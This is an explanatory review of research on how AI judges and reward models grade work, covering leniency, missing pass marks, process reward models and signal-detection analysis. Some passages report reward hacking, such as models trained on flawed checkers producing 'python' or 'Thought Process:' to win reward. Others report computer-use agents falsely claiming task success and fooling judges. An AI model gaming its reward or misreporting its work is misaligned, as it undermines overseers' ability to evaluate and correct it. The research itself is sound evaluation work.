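For their second study, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write 540 applications for three entry-level jobs, each at one of five quality levels chosen at random. A separate instance of the model then rated them without knowing the level. When it rated one application at a time on the verbal scale, its ratings were again too high. Most of the worst applications got a 2 or 3, and most of the next-worst got a 3 or 4. The model was more accurate on good applications.

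Joint rating worked much better here. On the scale defined by rank, groups of five produced about 20% of ratings at each level, close to the target. The average rating fell, whereas it had risen for the executives. Individual ratings also became more accurate, with the average distance from the intended level falling from 0.68 points to about 0.53. The remaining error means that some low scores can still go to the wrong people, even when the number of low scores is right.

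Weak applications were probably easier to rate low than weak executives because the evidence, such as vague claims and little relevant experience, was in the text. To put an executive in the bottom fifth, the model had to recall how the company had done, decide whether profit or long-term growth should count for more, and compare the result with hundreds of people who weren't in the prompt. When the standard is this vague and the evidence is missing, a model has little besides its general tendencies to go on. Rilke and Sliwka suggest, but did not test, that those tendencies come from training text, because public writing about leaders and managers' appraisals are both mostly positive.

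A third study gives some support to the idea that vague standards contribute to crowding. GPT-5-mini rated data-entry workers using a sample of their results and the average and spread for all workers. When the scale was defined by rank, its ratings showed neither leniency nor crowding, even when it rated one worker at a time. On the verbal scale, 56.5% of the ratings still fell on "meets expectations". The model had the same information for both scales, so the vague labels must have caused the difference.

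The results for executives and applicants are harder to compare, because the two studies differ in more than vagueness. The same model wrote and graded the applications, which probably differed in quality more obviously than real ones do. All three studies used a single model, so other judges may behave differently.

### Comparisons with human experts

Breaking a vague overall score into specific criteria doesn't always remove leniency. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with native-speaking experts on 302 answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. The judges and experts all used weighted rubrics, scored as in HealthBench but given as percentages.

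Four of the five judges scored higher than the experts on average, by 2.0 percentage points for Grok 4.3, 3.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.6 for Qwen Plus. GPT-5.4 scored 1.1 points lower. Errors on individual answers were much larger, ranging from about 10 points for GPT-5.4 to 13 for Grok 4.3. Grok's average error was small mostly because its high and low scores cancelled out.

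The design may have favoured leniency. The experts wrote penalty items only for mistakes they had found in that answer, so the correct verdict on every penalty item was "error present", and a judge's mistake on one could only raise the score. On the other items, judges could err in either direction. Only one expert graded each answer, so part of the gap may reflect that expert's strictness.

Judges can use the lower part of a scale when a task gives them reason to. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), AI agents handled 500 simulated customer-support cases, and five judges scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The judges' average scores for following the required procedure ranged from 2.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 3.0 (Gemma-4-31B), while most averages for respecting safety and policy limits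 were above 4.

A conversation passed only if it reached an acceptable outcome, scored at least 4 on both of those criteria, and contained no invented action or serious tool failure. Most conversations failed under every judge. The best agent, GPT-5.4, passed 33.8% of cases when GPT-5.5 was the judge and 58.6% when Gemma was. The judges had the same rubric, so this gap of about 25 percentage points comes from how each one applied it. The study has no human verdicts, so Gemma may have been too lenient, GPT-5.5 too strict, or both.

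### Harsh essay graders

Essay grading provides the clearest evidence against a general tendency toward high scores. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, 11 of the 12 AI judges were harsher than the human reference. On a 1,000-point scale, the judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human reference (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

The human scores in that test were of uncertain quality because they came from websites where students submit practice essays. But Sunkavalli also tested 11 of the judges on American essays that two trained raters had each scored, and all 11 were harsher than the raters. Averaged over four sets of essays, the gap ranged from 12% to 31% of the scale, depending on the judge. The two human raters differed by only about 1%. At one pass mark, the median judge failed an essay that a human rater had passed in 66% of all cases,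 while the second human rater failed an essay that the first had passed in 4%.

A new version of a model can grade much more harshly or leniently than the one before it. On the Brazilian essays, moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the average score by 45 points, and moving from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored the essays 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' average would fall by that same 133 points even if their writing had not changed. Scoring each essay several times wouldn't reveal the problem, because repeated scores agreed with one another but were no more accurate.

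AI graders may use the bottom of a scale more than people do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), five AI judges scored essays on traits such as grammar and cohesion. Human raters gave the lowest level in 11 of 3,096 ratings, or about 0.4%. The judges each made 1,548 ratings and gave the lowest level in 30 to 376 of them, or 2% to 24%, although they still compressed the scale overall. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that LLMs scored Estonian national exams about as accurately and consistently as human raters.

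A grader can also be harsh on average while giving weak work too much credit. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. At every university, each model's average mark was 0.8 to 4.2 points out of 100 below the lecturers' average. Yet the models' marks were on average 11.6 points higher than the lecturers' for assignments that lecturers had marked below 50, and 11.9 points lower for those they had marked at 70 or above. When the lecturers' marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by about 3.

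Part of this pattern may come from errors in the human marks. If a lecturer marks a decent essay too low, an accurate grader will seem too generous when researchers look only at essays with low human marks. Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting the American essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. Weak essays still gained relative to strong ones in two of the four sets, but the third showed no such effect and the fourth showed the reverse. Corsi and colleagues could not run this check because they had only one mark per assignment, so their figures for the weakest and strongest work are probably too large. The spread of the models' marks was only 46% to 83% of the lecturers', and this measurement doesn't depend on sorting the essays.

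Corsi and colleagues also tested a prompt that gave the expected share of each grade and told the model not to squeeze its marks into the middle. The instruction didn't make any model more accurate than giving the shares alone did. It made Claude less accurate and pushed Claude's and GPT-5.4's marks further down. Combining the three models didn't remove the compression either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent.

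British universities usually fail work marked below 40. The combined marks of the three models averaged about 61 and rose by only 0.27 points for each one-point rise in the lecturers' marks. If that trend continues to the bottom of the scale, an essay that lecturers marked at 35 would get about 53 from the models and pass, even though the models mark more harshly than the lecturers on average.

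## Why a reward model has no failing mark

The essay graders used scales with defined ends, so they could always give a low mark. A reward model trained on pairs of answers outputs a number with no maximum, no minimum and no point at which an answer fails, because of the formula developers commonly use to train it.

### Scores without a zero

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the model predicts that a person will prefer a to b with probability

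P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which makes people's choices as probable as possible.

Adding a constant c to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the model's predictions nor its training loss, because (r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) is still r(a) − r(b). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. Two reward models could therefore fit the data equally well even if one scores an answer 4 and the other scores the same answer −40.

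*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that fitting a Bradley-Terry model requires a constraint to determine the scores uniquely, and it uses the constraint that they sum to zero. This doesn't create a meaningful pass mark, because a set of very bad answers of varying quality will still include some positive scores.

Suppose people compare two answers to a question about a medicine. Both give a dangerous dose, but one advises checking with a pharmacist, and 73% of people prefer it. On another prompt, both answers are correct, and 73% prefer the clearer one. In each pair, a score of 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other fits these preferences perfectly. A pass mark of 0.5 would then pass the dangerous answer that mentions a pharmacist and fail the less clear of the two correct answers.

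Calling a reward model's scores inflated makes no sense, because inflation requires a fixed scale. A developer can subtract 100 from every score without changing anything that the training measured. Grading can be lenient only once someone picks a pass mark, and where that mark is set determines whether all, some or none of the answers pass.

The scores may still carry some information about absolute quality. One network scores the answers to all prompts, so if it has learned to reward factual accuracy, accurate answers may score higher on every prompt. But nothing in the training checks this, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calls the difficulty of finding a trustworthy acceptance threshold a key limitation of these models.

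### Picking the best of a bad set

In best-of-N selection, a common use of reward models, a system generates N answers to a prompt, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Because there is no pass mark, it returns an answer even when every candidate is bad.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a test on 500 role-playing questions, each with five to ten answers labelled good, normal or bad. Picking an answer at random would have returned a bad one for 69% of the questions. The answer that a Bradley–Terry reward model scored highest was still bad for 46%. Some questions may have had only bad answers, so any method of picking one answer would have returned a bad one.

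A system that selects the highest-scoring candidate answer can reject it if it scores below a pass mark, but any fixed mark becomes easier for bad answers to clear as the number of candidates grows. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) explains that reward scores contain errors and nearly every candidate on a hard prompt is bad, so each extra candidate is another chance for a bad answer to get a score that is much too high. In the paper's experiment, the number of bad selected answers that scored above the pass mark rose from 104 with one candidate per prompt to 210 with 32. This happened even though the average quality of the selected answers improved, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the problem.

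### Letting people reject every answer

Rho and Lee could set a pass mark because they had changed what they ask of labellers, who may now reject all the answers instead of choosing one. For J answers with scores r₁ to r_J, the model becomes

P(choose answer i) = e^(rᵢ) ÷ (1 + e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_J))

P(reject all) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_J)).

The 1 is e⁰, because the model fixes the score of the reject-all option at zero for every prompt. Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

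rᵢ = log(P(choose answer i) ÷ P(reject all)).

A positive score means people choose the answer more often than they reject all the answers. Adding a constant c to every answer's score now changes the predictions, because the reject-all option's score stays at zero.

In the medicine example, suppose labellers reject both dangerous answers 80% of the time and both correct answers 5% of the time.

| Answer | Score from pairs alone | Labellers who choose it | Labellers who reject both | Score with reject-all |
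|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose, advises checking | 1 | 14.6% | 80% | −1.7 |
| Dangerous dose | 0 | 5.4% | 80% | −2.7 |
| Correct and clear | 1 | 69.5% | 5% | 2.6 |
| Correct but less clear | 0 | 25.5% | 5% | 1.6 |

The answers in each pair are still one point apart, so the model predicts the same preferences as before, but both dangerous answers now score below zero. The standard can also vary with the prompt. Labellers may reject a factual answer for a small mistake that they would forgive in a poem.

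The formula treats a labeller's random errors as independent from one answer to the next, so it predicts that labellers will reject a set of answers less often as the set grows. For example, it predicts that they would reject a single answer with a score of −2 about 88% of the time, but a set of ten such answers only 42% of the time. Real people are unlikely to become so much more lenient when they see more bad answers. Rho and Lee consider the independence assumption tolerable for their purposes.

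People do reject both answers when they have the option. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes on pairs of model answers, and 17.0% of the votes were "both are bad". The share has been rising, which the paper attributes partly to voters' higher standards, so a pass mark based on old votes may be too lenient for current users.

Developers have not always kept such votes. Rho and Lee point out that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, could mark both responses as invalid, but its creators excluded those examples. Even if a developer drops only half of the reject-all votes to balance the dataset, every score rises by log 2, or about 0.69. An answer that people would accept half the time looks like one they would accept two-thirds of the time.

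Rho and Lee tested their method on a small scale. A language model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier with added random noise replaced human labellers and counted positive text as acceptable. Having a zero point did not make the reward model fail bad answers reliably. With 32 answers per prompt and a pass mark of zero, it still passed 54% of the top-scoring answers that were bad.

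The experiment therefore used a higher pass mark when there were more candidates. Suppose 90% of single answers to hard prompts score below a pass mark of zero. The chance that the best of 32 answers also scores below zero is 0.9³², or about 3%. For the best of 32 to fail 90% of the time, the pass mark has to be high enough that only about one answer in 300 exceeds it. The experiment used a mark of 0.60 for 16 candidates and 0.75 for 32. The system generated 16 answers, stopped if the best one passed, and otherwise generated 16 more.

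The higher marks cut false accepts from 210 to 63, raising the true negative rate (TNR) from 46% to 84%. But they increased false rejects from 74 to 548, lowering the true positive rate (TPR) from 95% to 66%. They rejected about three more good answers for each false accept they avoided. That may be worthwhile if the system can pass difficult requests to a person, but it would be a poor trade-off for a writing assistant. The experiment didn't test whether the method can learn different standards for different prompts, because the simulated labellers applied the same standard to every prompt.

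### Training on grades

Another way to fix the scale is to train on absolute grades. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 9 and uses the probability-weighted average as its score. This gives the scale a top and a bottom, but comparisons alone don't determine which grades mean "good". Training on a pair pushes the preferred answer's score towards 9 and the other's towards 1, even when both answers are excellent.

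The researchers therefore labelled the answers in each pair as good, normal or bad. Bad answers belong in grades 1 to 3, normal ones in 4 to 6 and good ones in 7 to 9, so when both answers in a pair are good, training separates them only within the top three grades. The researchers tested the model on 100 good and 100 bad answers that experts had picked. Without the labels, it already tended to score good answers above 5 and bad ones below 5, perhaps because language models learn from ordinary text that a 9 is better than a 2. With the labels, scores moved towards 7–9 for good answers and 1–3 for bad ones. The model's probabilities also became more reliable, and their average calibration error fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

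The labels did little to help the model rank answers. Average accuracy across four benchmarks changed by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points, depending on model size. The test of absolute quality also used clear-cut cases, although a pass mark matters most for borderline answers. In the role-playing test, the model with labels still returned a bad winner for 41% of questions, compared with 46% for the Bradley–Terry model. A system could at least refuse to return a winner graded 2.

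### Reward models for single steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Developers usually train them on steps labelled right or wrong, so they do have a failing mark, but many still pass most wrong steps.

For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions to mathematics problems, producing 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports results for more models on the same benchmark. The table combines both papers' results, in percent.

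| Model | TPR (right steps passed) | TNR (wrong steps failed) |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0 | 13.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79.1 | 48.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Skywork-7B | 30.1 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 82.9 | 58.2 |

Part of this leniency depends on what counts as a fault. About a quarter of the problems Song and colleagues used test for redundant or circular steps, and a redundant step can still be true. They found that process reward models did worse on these problems than on those with factual or logical errors.

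Two of the models in the table are strict. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) also found Skywork-PRM-7B to be strict: it failed 93.0% of wrong steps but passed only 22.7% of right ones. The strictest and most lenient models in the table are about equally bad at telling right steps from wrong ones. Skywork-7B passes 30% of right steps and 20% of wrong ones, while RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B passes 95% and 87%.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to training data in which most steps are correct. To correct it, they train a reward model on the difference between its scores for a right step and a wrong step that follow the same earlier steps, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They applied this method to Qwen-PRM-7B, which already had a pass mark. The share of wrong steps it failed (TNR) rose from 30.7% to 52.9%, and the share of right steps it passed (TPR) fell from 95.4% to 87.3%. The gap between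 the shares of right and wrong steps it passed grew from 26 to 40 percentage points, so the model became better at telling them apart as well as stricter.

### What lenient rewards do in training

Suppose a model in training writes two good answers and six bad ones to a prompt, and the lenient judge from the first worked example grades them. With a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the judge rewards on average 2 × 0.96 = 1.92 good answers and 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 bad ones, so about 70% of the rewarded answers are bad.

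A developer who simply trains the model to imitate rewarded answers will mostly be teaching it mistakes. Generating more answers doesn't help, because the mix stays the same. If g is the share of answers that are good, then the share of good answers among those that pass is

g·TPR ÷ (g·TPR + (1 − g)·(1 − TNR)),

which is 30% here. Agrawal and colleagues show that false accepts put a ceiling of this kind on best-of-N selection when the reward is only pass or fail, because the system can't tell one passing answer from another. False rejects alone create no ceiling. A judge that fails all the bad answers and half the good ones wastes effort, but with enough attempts a good answer will get through. With the TPR and TNR that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved on computer-use runs, where such judges can also supply training rewards, the share would be 73%.

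Group-relative training, the method Plesner and colleagues used, works better with lenient rewards because it favours answers whose rewards are above the group's average. In the example, the average reward is 0.80. Good answers average 0.96 and bad answers average 0.75, so the training still favours good answers on average, even though most of the rewarded answers are bad.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the strength of this effect. The average advantage of good answers over bad ones is

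J ÷ (spread of the rewards), where J = TPR + TNR − 1.

The lenient judge's J is 0.21, the same number that multiplied g in the earlier pass-rate equation. Dividing it by a spread of 0.40 gives 0.53. The same calculation for a perfect judge gives 1 ÷ 0.43, or 2.3, so the lenient judge provides less than a quarter as much useful signal as a perfect judge would.

When all eight answers pass, the model learns nothing from them. If the lenient judge passes 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones, the chance of this for a group of two good and six bad answers is 0.96² × 0.75⁶, or about 16%. A perfect judge would fail the six bad answers, so the model could always learn from such a group. If all eight answers are bad, a perfect judge fails them all and the model again learns nothing. The lenient judge will usually pass some and fail others, which pushes the model towards some bad answers for no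 good reason.

According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, the sign of J determines whether the model improves. As long as J is positive, errors slow the training but don't change where it ends. They tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a three-billion-parameter model learning to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Real training stops after a limited time, though, so slower learning usually means a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at a J of 0.3, the model in these experiments scored 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 with error-free rewards. Leniency therefore lowered the score somewhat more than an equal amount of strictness.

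The analysis assumes that a judge's errors are random, but real judges are often lenient towards particular features of an answer, and a model in training can learn to produce those features. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who made a checker for arithmetic tasks wrongly reward answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6% of the tasks, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which an LLM judge tended to accept phrases that merely introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". By contrast, programming tests that let some wrong programs through raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems, apparently because the model didn't learn to exploit the gaps.

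Process reward models can also damage the models they train. Gupta and Joshi cite a small model whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.1% to 31.2% during such training. In their own comparison, Agrawal and colleagues also report a score of 31.2% for a model trained with the original Qwen-PRM-7B, and 42.5% for one trained with their stricter version. The identical figure suggests that both papers describe the same run. If so, the stricter reward model reduced the damage but still left the model far worse than before training.

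Reward models can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM passed only 2.0% of the wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Strictness can hurt training too. In another study they cite, correcting a rule-based checker's false rejects raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

A judge's error rates can also change as the model it grades improves. In the survey, the true negative rate of one judge working without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. That was measured outside training, but something similar happened when a weak judge graded medical answers during training. Of the rubric items for which the model newly gained credit, the judge wrongly marked 39% as met at first and 65% later. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

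## Whether graders miss faults or decline to fail them

A grader can pass bad work because it missed a fault, or because it detected the fault but didn't count it as serious enough to fail the work. A stricter pass mark helps when the grader detected the fault, but mostly adds false rejects when the grader missed it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists separate the two explanations with signal detection theory, which they use to study how people pick out faint signals. In this theory, each piece of work gives the grader some amount of evidence that it is good. Good work gives more on average, but the amounts vary and overlap, and the grader passes everything above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for good work and for bad work, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies below the midpoint between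 those averages. Both follow from the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR):

d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

c = ½[z(TPR) − z(TNR)].

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(97.7%) is about 2. A grader with a d′ of 0 can't tell good work from bad. A positive c here means a lenient pass mark, although textbooks usually use the opposite sign. The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for good and bad work.

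The table applies them to four of the judges that Sun and colleagues tested on computer-use runs.

| Judge | TPR / TNR, all runs (%) | d′ | c | TPR / TNR, hard runs (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.7 / 87.7 | 2.61 | 0.15 | 72.1 / 65.2 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 / 80.3 | 2.81 | 0.55 | 90.7 / 45.5 | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1 / 54.9 | 2.49 | 1.12 | 97.7 / 2.5 | 0.04 | 1.98 |
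| GPT-5.2 | 73.0 / 92.2 | 2.03 | −0.40 | 30.2 / 77.3 | 0.23 | −0.63 |

On the full set, Qwen3-VL-235B caught far fewer failures than Claude Opus 4.6, but it distinguished failed runs from successful ones almost as well. These figures suggest that the two differ mainly in their pass marks. With a neutral pass mark (c = 0), Opus would correctly judge about 90% of successful runs and the same share of failed runs, and Qwen about 89% of each.

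On the hard runs, Qwen rejected 5 of the 198 failures and 2 of the 86 successes, nearly the same share of each. Its d′ on these runs is about zero, so no pass mark would help.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is clearly more lenient than Opus 4.6 on both sets. It also has a slightly higher d′, though the difference could be due to chance. With a stricter pass mark, it might do at least as well as Opus.

However, the full-set comparison makes Qwen look better than it is. Without the hard runs, the full set has 381 failures and 354 successes. Opus caught about 99% of those failures and Qwen 82%, and their d′ values are roughly 4.5 and 3.4. Opus is therefore more sensitive on both the hard runs and the rest. Pooling them hides this because it mixes obvious failures with failures that look like successes, and the evidence from such a mixture doesn't follow a single bell curve.

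Based on this split, roughly three-quarters of Qwen's false accepts look like missed faults. Qwen passed about 261 failed runs, of which 193 were hard runs, where it couldn't tell failures from successes. The other 68 were easier, and a stricter pass mark could have caught many of them.

The assumption of equal spread matters too. If the evidence varied half as much for good runs as for bad ones, the averages would lie 1.9 standard deviations apart for Opus on the full set but only 1.3 for Qwen, measured by the spread of the bad runs. Testers can't estimate the two spreads from one TPR and one TNR. They have to move the pass mark without changing sensitivity and see how both rates change. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tried to do this by changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In 168,000 trials with three models, this shifted the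 criterion but also changed sensitivity.

With those cautions, the same calculation suggests that some of the graders described earlier differ mainly in strictness. Claude Opus 4.8 passed most of the invalid university-level proofs it judged, while GPT-5.5 failed most of them. Their d′ values are close (1.5 and 1.4) and their c values are far apart (1.05 and 0.09), so GPT-5.5 was stricter but no better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. On programming feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than twice as much bad work as the typical judge in the worked example, but both have a d′ of about 1.1.

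Training can also move a grader's criterion without improving its sensitivity. When Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge computer-use runs, its criterion (c) fell from 1.0 to 0.0 on the full set, and its sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.5 to 2.2. The trained model was still more useful because its true negative rate (TNR) rose from 60% to 86%.

A lenient pass mark isn't always a mistake. If false accepts and false rejects do equal harm, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

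c = ln(g ÷ (1 − g)) ÷ d′,

where g is the base rate. For programming feedback, with 92.5% of the work good and a d′ of 1.1, the best c is 2.3, which is even more lenient than the typical judge's 1.2. The computer-use runs were only 43% good, so the best pass mark there would have been slightly strict. Most of those judges were lenient anyway.

### Good rankings with a bad pass mark

A judge's output probabilities can show whether it has evidence that its verdicts don't reflect. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered "yes" every time. Still, when a valid conclusion was paired at random with an invalid one, the model's probability of "yes" relative to "no" was higher for the valid one 89% of the time.

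The researchers then required a larger margin in favour of "yes" before counting the answer as a pass. This change alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on types of argument they hadn't used to set the margin. Putting four worked examples in the prompt was about as effective, mostly because it moved the pass mark in the same way. The model already leaned towards "yes" before its instruction training, so politeness training did not create the bias in this case.

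The same model also answered "yes" to every question in a maze task, where it had to check the final position after a series of moves. On the longer paths, its output probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones only 54% of the time. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 58%. A new pass mark could therefore recover almost nothing here, although the verdicts looked just like those on the logic problems.

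The tasks were artificial, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. On the logic problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a sensible pass mark and was 93% accurate without correction.

Larger commercial models show a similar split. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes a pilot study in which four of them judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Whatever the prompt, none of the models labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked an AI message as more likely to be AI than a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, so a different cut-off would have made its answers much better. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings got the order right only 20% to 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Changing the cut-off can't fix that, because it leaves the order of the messages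 unchanged.

Telling a model the base rate may not produce the right pass mark either. In Laubrock's main experiments, most post-trained models changed their answers more than the information justified when told what share of the texts was AI-written.

Sun and colleagues looked for the same split in finer ratings of the 440 successful computer-use runs. Judges rated each run's efficiency and its alignment, meaning whether the agent kept to what the user wanted. The researchers scored these ratings on whether the judge gave the right level and on whether it ranked better runs above worse ones. A judge that gives every run the same rating gets 50% on both scores.

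| Judge | Right level (%) | Right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0 | 55.8 |

Most judges were slightly more accurate at ranking the runs than at scoring them, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the ratings are miscalibrated. For example, the judges gave nearly every run the top mark for alignment. But the gap in accuracy between ranking and scoring is at most five points, and even GPT-5.5 got the order right only two-thirds of the time. Better-placed cut-offs would help a little, but most of the problem is that the judges can't detect the differences in quality.

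### Trusting the agent's account

Sun and colleagues also tested what the verdicts depend on by varying the judges' input, which is usually five screenshots plus the agent's written reasoning and actions.

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Different screenshots, or no marker showing where the agent clicked | 5–7% |
| Same input, run again with some randomness | 6–9% |
| No written reasoning | 11.6% |
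| No written reasoning or actions | 22.7% |

Changing the screenshots had no more effect than rerunning the judge. Removing all of the agent's text flipped more than a fifth of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. A confident claim of success therefore influences judges, even though the prompt warned them that the action history might falsely claim success. In one failed run that fooled judges, the agent never ran a command the task required but said it had finished.

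The flips don't prove that such claims cause most of the leniency. The text also records what the agent typed and clicked, which the last few screenshots may not show, and the judges were less accurate without it. The agent's reasoning, where it would make most of its claims, accounted for a much smaller part of the effect.

Sometimes the judge lacks the evidence it needs. On OSWorld, an older set of desktop tasks, the accuracy of eight judges fell from 76% to 57% once runs went past 16 steps, and their rate of false accepts rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the last five screenshots not being enough to confirm that a long task is complete. But on their own benchmark, accuracy showed no trend as the number of screenshots rose from one to sixteen.

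Asking several judges doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges were each 90% accurate and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time, but the vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the runs, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that passes everything and one that fails everything would together reach 100%.

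Shared mistakes aren't always lenient. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, all five judges wrongly answered "no" for every error in a sample from one set of dialogues. When judges agree this closely, the human label may be wrong or the criterion may be poorly worded.

Extra reasoning helps weak judges more than strong ones. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.4. GPT-5.5 gained 1.4 points when its reasoning effort went from medium to very high. A judge that reasons longer over the same misleading record often reaches the same verdict.

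### Why passing is the default

A judge usually has to find something wrong with a piece of work before failing it. If the judge finds nothing, it passes the work, whether or not it looked carefully.

Suppose a judge fails work whenever it notices a fault, but has only a 40% chance of noticing each one. It will pass 60% of work with one fault, 22% of work with three, and almost all good work, since there is nothing to find. This produces the familiar combination of a high TPR and a low TNR, even though the judge is not reluctant to give failing verdicts. Work with a single serious fault is especially likely to pass.

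A stricter judge would pass work only after confirming that it meets every requirement. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) applies this standard when it checks judges' explanations. An explanation must support every required part of the criterion to justify a pass, but one missing or contradicted part is enough to justify a fail. A pass therefore takes more work to justify, but a judge can write "pass" without doing any of that work. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether judges notice that a cited document is out of date, uses the term "bare pass" for a verdict on faulty work when the verdict contains no findings.

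Requiring confirmation can also make a judge fail correct answers. If an answer must meet nine requirements, and a judge recognises each met requirement 95% of the time, the judge will pass only 63% of fully correct answers.

A judge can explain its verdict without having checked anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies judges that read arguments for and against an answer. Some restated a debater's claim as if they had verified it, and others built a plausible derivation for a wrong answer. Reviewers classed 30% to 75% of one weak judge's correct rejections as "lucky" because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them.

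The default matters less when faults are easy to find. A judge with the right answer in its prompt only has to compare the two answers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of a rule-based checker on about 70,000 answers to exam questions with whole-number solutions. The two graders agreed 99.3% of the time. GPT-5 was more lenient in 351 cases and stricter in 132.

A grader has much more to compare when answers are long. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish professional exam. GPT-4o scored the AI-written answers between 85 and 90. The examiners gave all of them lower marks, and two of those marks were 29 points apart. GPT-4o also overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the examiners listed. Using a lower pass mark wouldn't explain why GPT-4o's scores were so close together, so it probably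 missed most of the faults.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers without a reference. As problems got harder, the judges passed fewer of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. The judges often tried to solve the problem themselves, made a mistake, and then rejected a correct answer that differed from theirs.

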